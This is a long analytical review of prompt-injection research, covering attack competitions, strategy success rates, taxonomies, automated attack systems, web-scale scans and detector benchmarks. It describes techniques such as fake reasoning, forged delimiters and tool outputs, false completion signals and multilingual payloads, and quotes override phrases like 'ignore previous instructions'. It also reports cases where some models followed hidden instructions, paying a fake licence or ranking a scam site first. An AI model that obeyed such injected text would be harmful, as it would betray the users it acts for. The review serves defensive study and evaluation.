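Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. Newer models have since replaced those in the competition. When the researchers reran a set of stored attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

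### Who made the attempts

Overall, 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded, but neither figure directly measures the chance that a planted document works. The rate per attempt counts an attack that worked as a failure if nobody submitted it. The rate per submission leaves out attempts that participants saw fail and chose not to submit.

Effort was also very uneven. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of all attempts, averaging nearly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. The competition's rates therefore mostly reflect what these 50 people tried and how skilled they were.

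### Strategies in the Arena

The researchers had a language model describe the strategies in every participant submission. They grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced those to 27 strategies, which they inspected by hand. They then labeled every attempt with strategies from this list, about four per attempt.

The highest-ranked strategy is the fake chain of thought, text that imitates the model's reasoning. The table lists it with the strategies most similar to language switching, burying and false completion signals.

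| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought | 4.3% | 13,878 | 5% |
| Fake syntax and delimiters | 4.0% | 56,603 | 21% |
| Fake user and assistant messages | 3.7% | 56,909 | 21% |
| Forged tool or service outputs | 3.7% | 38,100 | 14% |
| Embedding in legitimate context | 3.4% | 103,305 | 38% |
| Multilingual text | 1.9% | 1,550 | 0.6% |

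(The paper labels these counts "submissions", but several of the 27 exceed the total number of submissions. Together they come to four per attempt, so they must count attempts.)

Multilingual text ranks near the bottom, with only emotional manipulation clearly lower. Its success rate is based on about 30 successes. The strategy had little chance to help in this competition, because the researchers define it as using other languages *to evade filters*, and the organisers had asked for the filters to be off. A Japanese sentence had no English-trained detector to evade, though it could still have worked by confusing the model.

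Embedding in legitimate context, the fourth most common strategy, uses wording that makes the payload look like part of a normal email or a trusted source. The scenarios fixed the position of the injected text, so participants could not bury it deep in a long file. The rate of 3.4 per cent therefore doesn't measure the effect of the volume or position of the surrounding text.

The competition has no separate success rate for false completion signals because none of its 27 strategies is just a notice that the user's task is complete. Fake user and assistant messages resemble the invented conversation in *TopicAttack*, and fake delimiters can make one part of the context seem to end and another begin. Forged outputs include tool results, as well as fake logs and service messages that lead up to an ordinary injected instruction.

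Small differences in the table mean little. Of the 27 strategies, 21 have a higher success rate than the overall 3.2 per cent, including embedding, which seems to do slightly better. This is possible because successful attempts had more strategy labels, about 4.3 on average by the published rates and counts, compared with 4.0 for all attempts. On average, each success therefore counted towards the rates of slightly more strategies than each failure did. For every strategy in the table, attempts without it succeeded between 3.0 and 3.2 per cent of the time.

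### Frequency, association and effect

The frequency of a technique is how often attackers use it. Its association with success is the difference in success rate between attempts that use it and attempts that don't. Its effect is how much the success rate would change if someone added it to an attack and kept the model, the scenario and the rest of the attack the same. The competition's figures measure frequency and association, but people usually want to know the effect when they choose a defence or judge how dangerous a technique is.

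A technique can be strongly associated with success even if it has no effect. Suppose a skilled participant succeeds in 6 per cent of attempts and a beginner in 1 per cent, whatever technique they use. Each makes 1,000 attempts, and the skilled participant uses fake reasoning in 500 of them while the beginner uses it in 100.

| | Attempts | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fake reasoning | 500 + 100 | 30 + 1 | 5.2% |
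| Without fake reasoning | 500 + 900 | 30 + 9 | 2.8% |

Fake reasoning seems nearly to double the success rate, although it makes no difference to either person.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that people who always follow one strategy can bias the ranking of strategies. One participant wrote all 63 successful attacks that share the competition's most widely successful template, which presents the exchange as a simulation. Framing a task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded roughly 340 times in total, so this person may account for nearly a fifth of those successes. The researchers left such attacks in because they saw no clear way to correct for them.

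Participants also chose which model to attack. If they used Japanese only on models that had resisted everything else, multilingual text would have a low success rate even if it helped. Attempts also used about four strategies each, so the success rate of fake conversations may be due to the forced replies or claims of authority used with them.

Measuring the effect of translation would take a further experiment. The organisers could take a few hundred stored attacks, translate only the injected instruction, and run both versions on the same models and scenarios. Each version would need several runs, because some attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on.

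### Which attacks work on other models

A transfer test was the closest the competition came to such a comparison. The researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran this same set on the 13 original models and two more, leaving out scenarios with images for models that can't read them. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, 51 per cent on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5.

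Attacks that had beaten resistant models also tended to work on other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 25 to 64 per cent of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness that many models share.

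The scenarios may explain part of this. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards its published rate. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks written for them would work on most models, even with ordinary wording. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would remove this problem. Participants could also rework an attack that had succeeded on one model until it beat another, and an attack developed on several models is more likely to work on all of them.

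Kimi K2 was the only model tested both with and without reasoning. Attacks on it succeeded 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without. Reasoning might also have somewhat lowered the rates for the ten models that ran without it, but the results from one model are not enough to show that.

The strategies also ranked differently in the transfer test. Fake conversations, fake delimiters and text shaped like a tool call had the highest success rates, at about 30 per cent each, followed by fake chains of thought at 27 per cent. Every attack in this set had already worked once, mostly on the less resistant models, so these rates measure how well successful attacks transfer, not which strategy an attacker should try first.

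### LLMail-Inject: attackers facing live defences

LLMail-Inject was a public competition in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The assistant's defences included detectors that classify incoming text, markings that set outside text apart from instructions, a monitor for signs that the model had drifted from the user's task, and a language model acting as judge. Participants could see how an attack fared and revise it. Only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition combined achieved their objective.

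Damianakis and Psounis used their taxonomy, PIAtlas, to compare what these attackers wrote with what researchers put into benchmarks. PIAtlas sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of what the attacker requests or how the text reaches the model. For a fixed request, such as the one for "heron", it classifies the other things the attacker can change to get the model to comply. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques, and one attack can belong to several classes.

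| Class | What the attacker changes | Curated templates | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily an inspector can read it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or world in which the model acts | 14% | 4% |
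| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

The percentages come from 8,663 attack templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 come from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 are a random sample from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. A language model labelled the templates and quoted the words that supported each label. The only human check came from the first author, who helped design the classes and independently labelled 300 templates. The two sets of classes had an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1.

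The templates are part of a larger corpus of 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets. The corpus over-represents English text and attacks on email assistants. The largest known collection of attacks, more than 40 million submissions to the security company Lakera's game Gandalf, remains private.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Obfuscation includes switching languages, burying an instruction in noise, encoding it, misspelling it, rewording it, splitting it into pieces, and writing it as data or code. So the 69 per cent doesn't mean that two-thirds of the LLMail-Inject attackers wrote in another language. Structural spoofing is also a broad category, which includes fake completion, invented conversations, forged tool results and many kinds of fake tags.

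PIAtlas divides burying in the wider sense among several classes. It counts an instruction worded as a step in the user's task as instruction manipulation, and one with a business pretext as social engineering. It doesn't record where in a document the attacker places the text.

The comparison is still informative about benchmarks. Researchers often evaluate defences on Agent Security Bench, AgentDojo, InjecAgent (another benchmark for agents that call tools) and AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. In all four together, only four templates count as obfuscated, and those four do so because they write a tool's arguments as data. None of the four benchmarks, then, appears to contain a template that switches language or buries the instruction in noise. A defence can score perfectly on all of them without ever having met either technique. (Because the templates omit the request where possible,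 the labels could miss a Hungarian request inside an English frame.)

False completion signals are better represented, but in few wordings. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, pairing each of 400 attack tools with five wordings. Two of the five wordings contain a false completion signal, which matches the 40 per cent of the benchmark's templates that count as structural spoofing. Those 800 templates make up about half of all structural spoofing in the curated set, but they use only two wordings, 400 times each.

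Much of the gap in social engineering between the curated templates and the LLMail-Inject competition also comes from the weight of one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which contains no social engineering. Without it, social engineering would appear in about 52 per cent of curated templates instead of 29, much closer to the competition's 67. The gap in obfuscation is real, because removing the benchmark would raise obfuscation in the curated templates only from 5 to between 9 and 10 per cent.

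Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark cover all six classes with several different templates, publish the share of each class, and include attacks by people who could adapt to a defence. Readers could then see which kinds of attack a defence has faced. In the curated set, all but four of the 252 obfuscated templates also belong to another class, so even a benchmark with many obfuscated templates would need matched versions without obfuscation to measure its effect.

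### Why popularity is not effectiveness

The LLMail-Inject sample includes both failed and successful attacks, and nearly all the submissions failed. If obfuscation appeared in 69 per cent of all attacks and 69 per cent of the successful ones, it would have no association with success. The published shares show how often each class appears, so readers can't tell from them whether obfuscation was unrelated to success or doubled the success rate.

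Attackers may favour a technique because they read about it, because other participants recommended it, or because it got past one detector, even though another part of the defence then stopped the attack. Participants can also submit many variations on one idea, which makes the idea more common without making it more effective.

Attackers' choice of technique seems to depend on the defences they face. In the Arena, which ran without filters, participants encoded or hid text in 9 per cent of attempts and used other languages in 0.6 per cent. Against LLMail-Inject's defences, 69 per cent of the sampled templates used obfuscation. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because PIAtlas also counts rewording and instructions written as data or code. But we would also expect such a difference if people obfuscate mainly to get past a detector. Obfuscation might then add nothing to an attack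 on an unprotected model, or even make it less likely to succeed, yet determine whether an attack works when a detector reads the text first.

### An automated attacker with a menu of strategies

Competitions need hundreds of people, so researchers have also built programs that write attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, compared two on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. One, TAP, uses a language model to write several attacks and a second model to score the agent's responses from 1 to 10. It then keeps the best attacks and asks for improved versions. The other, GCG, surrounds a fixed instruction with strings of characters and replaces parts of those strings step by step, using the target model's internal calculations as a guide. GCG needs full access to the model, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models and then tried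 the resulting attacks on GPT-5.

In the table, a single-task attack was written for one pair of tasks, and a universal attack is one frame meant to work with any request placed inside it. GPT-5 wrote the TAP attacks, including those against itself.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | under 1% |
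| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |

TAP's universal and single-task attacks had nearly equal success rates on GPT-5, but the universal attack worked on more task pairs. It succeeded at least once in four independent runs on 30 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 14 per cent for the single-task attack. The single-task attacks were more reliable on the pairs where they worked.

The instructions to TAP's attacking model listed 13 strategies for single-task attacks, which it could combine freely. One was to switch or mix languages. Another was to mislead the agent, for example into believing that the user's task was complete or irrelevant, or that the attacker's goal was what the user really wanted. For universal attacks, the instructions also suggested text that marks the end of the preceding context. The separate effects of language switching and false completion claims are unknown,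 because the researchers didn't test the attack with individual strategies removed and don't report how often the attacking model used each one.

According to the paper's description of the successful attacks, many of those on Qwen3-4B posed as system alerts or used a separator to cut the injected text off from the rest of the tool's result, which is close to a completion signal without the fake answer. A generic claim of authority often worked at the first attempt. The search stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, so in those cases it ended before the attacking model could try other methods, such as writing in Hungarian. The absence of foreign-language attacks from the description is therefore weak evidence that they don't work.

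The same override messages largely failed on GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded fitted the user's task. In one, a bill contained payment instructions that sent the money to the attacker's account. In another, a notice presented deleting a file as a required step before creating the calendar event the user wanted. Requests that passed for part of the job also tended to succeed in the results on burying. But the evidence is a handful of examples. The single-task attacks succeeded on only about 11 of the 80 pairs, and the researchers don't say how many followed each pattern.

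Success rates depended heavily on the skill of the attacking model. When the smaller GPT-5 mini wrote the universal attacks, the success rate fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent on GPT-5, even though the list of strategies was the same. A program that chooses badly from a good list can therefore make every strategy on it look weak, as would a competition full of beginners.

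### Comparing programs with people

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) present PIMiner, an attack system that records what worked and what failed during training and uses these notes when it attacks a new scenario. They trained it partly on 20 of the Arena's scenarios and tested it on the other 21, counting a scenario as beaten if any of up to ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Scenarios beaten within ten attempts |
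|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% (16 of 21) |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% (13 of 21) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% (9 of 21) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% (1 of 21) |

On Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner's first attempt succeeded in 28.6 per cent of scenarios, which Wang and colleagues contrast with the 1.0 per cent that human participants achieved. The two figures have different denominators. The human rate counts every attempt, including those by beginners and the many failures before a person finds a wording that works. PIMiner's rate excludes the exploratory attempts it made during training, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models it trained on.

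People beat Opus 4.5 in a larger share of scenarios than PIMiner did. In the competition, they eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent), compared with one of 21 for PIMiner. They also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But people needed about 12,000 attempts on Opus, whereas PIMiner had ten per scenario. PIMiner clearly uses its attempts more efficiently than the average participant. Nobody has yet tested whether it would find as many weaknesses in Opus with 12,000 attempts.

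## Injections found on the open web and in deployed products

In an experiment, researchers supply both the injected instruction and the agent that reads it. On the open web, an instruction can stay on a page for years before any agent reads it, and the agent may then ignore it. Anyone assessing real cases therefore has to distinguish whether a page contains an instruction, whether an agent has read it, and whether it has harmed a person or company. Large scans measure how often pages contain such instructions. There is less evidence about whether agents read them, and very little about harm.

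### What the scans searched for

Researchers search for stock phrases and inspect the matches because there are too many web pages to check individually. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and security reports, then substituted synonyms to bring the total to 3,963. Google searched several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each of two to three billion pages, for similar popular phrases. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people review the results. Sewani, of the security company Forcepoint, started from four English phrases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two were versions of "ignore previous instructions",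 and two addressed any language model reading the page.

Such phrases also appear in articles that explain prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions meant for a machine.

None of Sewani's four phrases would match a Hungarian request for "heron", so his sample can't show how common injections in other languages are. Google says its archive comes from the English-speaking web, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that their method may miss injections that are obfuscated or not in English.

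The scans are no better at finding the other two techniques. A remark that summaries should mention the company's Heron programme contains no stock phrase, and neither does a fake summary followed by a polite request. A search would normally find such text only if its author had also included a blunt order to the model. One of the main findings, Khodayari and colleagues' report that 99 per cent of their injections try to override the model's task, is therefore partly circular, because many of their search phrases are orders to do so. They also labelled the injections by technique, but none of their eight labels covers false completion signals or language switching.

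Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. It would also miss injected instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower bound.

### A few sites with many injections

The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched. They came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the scan. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. These searches looked only for matching phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

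Many of the injections are copies. The team grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 per cent of the injections. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on a single host, and together they account for 2,811 injections, or 18 per cent of the total.

The table shows what the injections were apparently for. One injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of the total | Hosts |
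|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or degrading its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or system prompts | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but most of it consists of requests for nonsense, such as random numbers. Site operators had written 78 per cent of all the injections themselves, and the most common targets were crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. Much of what the scan found therefore looks like site owners protesting against these crawlers. An agent working for an ordinary user could still read the same text and return random numbers instead of a summary.

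Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advice for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. It saw few attempts to steal data and little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers had published.

Google also reports that injections it labels malicious, which try to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers. If there were few at first, a 32 per cent rise could mean only a few dozen more. A single site can also contain hundreds of copies of one injection, so one site owner could change the total considerably.

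Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. But when Khodayari and colleagues checked the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third had disappeared, for example because a listing had expired.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani thinks identical wording on several sites suggests organised tooling, but site owners copying a well-known joke from each other would produce the same pattern.

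### Several languages and false boundaries on one page

In its 2026 report, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted the methods attackers used to get past a model's safeguards. Social engineering, such as false claims of authority, made up 85.2 per cent of them, false syntax 7.0 per cent, and instructions in several languages 2.1 per cent. Unit 42 published only percentages, so 2.1 per cent could represent a handful of cases or several hundred.

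In the false-syntax attacks, the injected text contains characters that seem to close the surrounding data structure, followed by invented entries. In Unit 42's example, one entry records that a validation check ended in approval. This is close to a false completion signal for a single step, because the injected text already supplies the result of a check the model was supposed to make.

In December 2025, Unit 42 first reported a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contains 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Hidden text includes claims that a compliance team has already validated the advertisement and that new system instructions have replaced the old ones. The page also repeats the command to approve the advertisement in several languages, including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew.

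The experiments on language switching replaced the English instruction with a translation, which often weakened the attack. This page keeps the English and adds the translations, so the attacker loses nothing if a model follows Hebrew instructions poorly, and gains if a filter blocks only the English. The page combines so many methods that no one could credit a success to any one of them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system.

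Two of Sewani's ten pages also used false boundaries, with tags imitating those around a system message. One was written to send agents to a site's administration page on the pretext of a security assessment, and the other to make the model refuse to answer. Neither is described as containing a claim that the user's task was finished.

Some pages appear in more than one of these reports. For example, Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Adding up the reports' totals would therefore count some attacks twice.

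### What reaches the model

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Others were in comments in the page's source code or in data written for search engines. An agent that receives the full server response can read all of these, but one that receives only the page's extracted text can't see the headers.

In a small test reported in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, each in a different place. The text extractor dropped two of them, one in a source-code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text. They were in a block set not to display, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element and a visible note.

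Saxton then asked his own AI system about the bins in three ways, one of which used an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. The page listed a subscription at £52, but one of the injected instructions was to say it was free. All three answers gave the correct price and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton found no new files, tasks, emails or agents afterwards. This was one page and one person's system, but it shows that injected text can reach a model with tools and have no effect.

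Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages, each with a different real injection, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. They counted an injection as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

| What the model received | Followed the injected instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
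| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. But the longer formats also exceeded some models' limits, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injection. If some of the 100 instructions were in headers, the plain text omitted them, and the plain-text rate among models that received an instruction would be higher than 3.9 per cent.

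Models with up to eight billion parameters did worst, following 8.0 per cent of the injections in plain text. The two closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, together followed the injection in five of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs of the whole experiment, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. None of the models had tools, so the test can't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

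In a similar test, Howard (2026, *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex a PDF of a five-question algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. A second version looked the same on the page, but its extractable text had additions, including a sixth problem and requests for the assistant's identity and a cryptographic signature.

Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither visibly complied with the other two requests. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions. The sixth problem looked like the rest of the quiz, so solving it fits the finding that models more readily follow injected requests that resemble the user's task. But Howard ran each version only once per assistant. It's also debatable whether this was a successful attack, because the user had asked for complete answers and both assistants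 disclosed that the problem wasn't on the printed page.

### Exploits and fraudulent sites

Security researchers have also broken into everyday products. Damianakis and Psounis list several working exploits that vendors have confirmed. One of them, EchoLeak, could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. A second let attackers run code through GitHub Copilot, and a third let them take over an account in an AI browser. A confirmed exploit shows that a product was vulnerable, but not that criminals used the exploit.

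Criminal intent is clearer in two campaigns from mid-2026. The security company Zscaler found both and tested their pages on AI agents, as it reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first campaign used a website made to look like documentation for a Python library. Hidden text and search-engine data on the page presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. Visitors could pay by card or in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and received a fake access key. Human developers could also see the payment options. Zscaler traced similar sites through ten code repositories belonging to the same attacker.

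The wording buries the injection by making the payment look like a routine step in a programming task. The second campaign was more direct: it imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid an order to ignore earlier instructions and rank the fake site first in searches for the real one.

To test the first site, Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and payment and ran it on 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, but the test environment contained no real money. Four of the models, or 15 per cent, paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so this figure can't be converted to a rate per attempt.

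The test also doesn't separate injection from ordinary fraud. A model may pay for the licence because of the hidden instruction, or because the visible page presents the library as real and requiring a key, which might also convince a human developer. Running the same page with the visible payment options but without the hidden text would have shown how much the injection increased payments.

For the DeBank imitation, Zscaler asked the models which sites were trustworthy. None accepted the fake when they also had the official site for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared alongside other web sources that didn't include the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

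There is little evidence that either campaign made money from AI agents. The attacker's Ethereum wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the sum the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attacker may have set the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

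OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless says in its AI-generated summary that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler documents payments by AI agents only in its own test. There could still have been real losses, because card payments, unlike transfers to an Ethereum wallet, leave no public record.

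## How defences and current models perform against these injections

Most of the real injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected failed against models with no defence beyond their training. But an attacker can rewrite a failed injection and try again, so a company whose agents can send money or files is still at risk. Developers therefore screen documents with a detector, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, train the model to keep to the user's request, or limit what an agent can do after reading an outside file. These defences respond to different properties of the text, so writing an injection in Hungarian, burying it in 200 pages of delivery figures or adding a fake summary may defeat one defence and not affect another.

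### Detectors on pages from real websites

A detector reads a document and decides whether it contains an injected instruction. It can be a small model built for this purpose or a general model with a prompt that describes what to look for. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, each made up of a page with an injection and a clean copy of that page. In 83 per cent of pairs, the injection comes unchanged from a live website, and the team rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

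The table shows results on pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. The share of injections caught can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 94% | 7.4% |
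| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is the team's own detector, with only 0.8 billion parameters. It learned from 29,500 pairs in the same collection, so the test pages resembled its training data more closely than a new attacker's pages would. The general models had no such training. Most of them caught nearly every injection but also flagged between one in seven and one in five clean pages. (The figures for Opus 5.5 leave out the 4 to 5 per cent of pages on which it gave no valid verdict, mostly because it refused.)

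On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 98 per cent of injections and flagged 1.4 per cent of clean pages. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that claim a user preference, offer a tool or assign the model a role, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. A request worded as part of the page may therefore be easier to miss once the page is converted to plain text.

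### Few injections in other languages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the languages of each page and its injection separately. These are the counts for ten of the languages.

| Language | Pages with an injection | Injections | Injections in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 | 314 |
| French | 1,180 | 734 | 158 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 | 123 |
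| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 | 147 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 | 73 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 | 17 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 | 16 |
| Hungarian | 62 | 19 | 7 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 | 4 |

The injection shares no language with its page in 24.4 per cent of pairs, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages. Injection writers seem to paste English text into such pages far more often than they translate it, but the collection method may exaggerate this. A page became a candidate only if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it, and it stayed only if three language models, voting twice each, cast at least four votes for an injection. The benchmark would therefore exclude a Hungarian injection that those models failed to recognise.

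The paper gives no detection rates by language or by type of website. For most languages, the test set has too few injections to give a useful estimate of the rate. A detector that caught all seven Hungarian injections could still have a true detection rate of only 65 per cent.

Buried instructions and false completion signals are also scarce. The team labelled 96 per cent of the injections as explicitly worded and 398 as stealthy, and 41 were at the end of a long document. One category, with 212 cases, covers injections that imitate delimiters, but no category covers false completion signals. The scores in the first table therefore mainly measure how well detectors catch explicit commands in English.

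BrowseSafe-Guard's design should help against injections buried in long documents. It divides a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one and uses the highest score for the whole page. The request for "heron" should therefore score about the same in a 200-page report as in a two-page one. But a long clean report is more likely to cause a false alarm because it has more windows. If each window had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a report with 100 windows would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. The general models received at most the first 40,000 characters of the Markdown, so they could not detect anything placed later.

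### False alarms when injections are rare

A detector makes a false negative when it passes a document that contains an injection, and a false positive when it flags a clean one. In *BrowseSafe++*, half of all pages contain an injection. In most companies the share would be far lower, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false positives among its flags.

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents a month, of which one in 1,000 contains an injected instruction. With BrowseSafe-Guard's rates on Markdown, the company can expect these results:

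| | Contains an injection | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 7,393 |
| Passed | 6 | 92,507 |

Only 94 of the 7,487 flags are correct, or 1.3 per cent. If *b* is the share of documents with an injection, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of clean documents it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When injections are rare (*b* is small), lowering the false-alarm rate *f* raises the share of flags that are correct far more than raising the detection rate *r* does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, at which BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 0.88 per cent of clean Markdown pages and caught about 84 per cent of injections. At that threshold, the company would get 879 false alarms instead of 7,393, and about 9 per cent of flags would be correct, but it would miss 16 injections instead of 6.

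Such totals can also hide a weakness in one language. If two of the 100 injections were in Hungarian and the detector missed both, its overall detection rate would fall by only two percentage points.

False alarms also stop legitimate work. In another test, the team put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced every flagged page with a notice that it had been blocked. On clean pages, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9 to 91.2 per cent.

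### A detector for English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested a detector separately in two languages. They machine-translated attacks and documents from Yi and colleagues' benchmark into Bangla, so each injected instruction is in the same language as the document that contains it. The detector combines a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a simpler program that looks for short sequences of characters typical of attacks.

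The combined detector caught 89 per cent of injections. Its F1 score, which combines the share of injections caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.92 overall and differed by 0.05 between the languages. The paper says its test set has about ten attacks for every clean sample, but another detector flagged practically everything and was right 71 per cent of the time, so about 71 per cent of the samples must be attacks. On that basis, the combined detector flagged about 11 per cent of clean samples, which would be far too many for the company in the example.

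Muhtadi and Tazwar then ran seven open-weight models with and without the detector. These are the average attack success rates.

| | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| With the detector | 21.2% | 20.2% |

Without the detector, Bangla attacks succeeded less often than English ones on average, but more often on three of the seven models. The detector lowered the English success rate by 9.9 percentage points and the Bangla rate by 5.8. The reductions differed most on Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate fell from 41 to 11 per cent in English and from 45 to 33 per cent in Bangla.

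The researchers suggest that some Bangla attacks evade the detector. But when the detector flags a document, the system only adds a security warning in both languages to the model's instructions, so the attacks may instead succeed because the models follow this warning less when the document is in Bangla. Another possible cause is that the detector's language model reads at most 256 tokens. Bangla usually needs more tokens than English for the same content, so an injection near the end of a Bangla document is more likely to fall outside this limit. To check whether the attacks evaded the detector, the researchers could compare how often it flagged the successful attacks in each language.

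Machine translation also makes the result hard to apply to Bangla written by people. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that translation can weaken an instruction and can leave traces that make an attack easier to detect.

### Signals from the model itself

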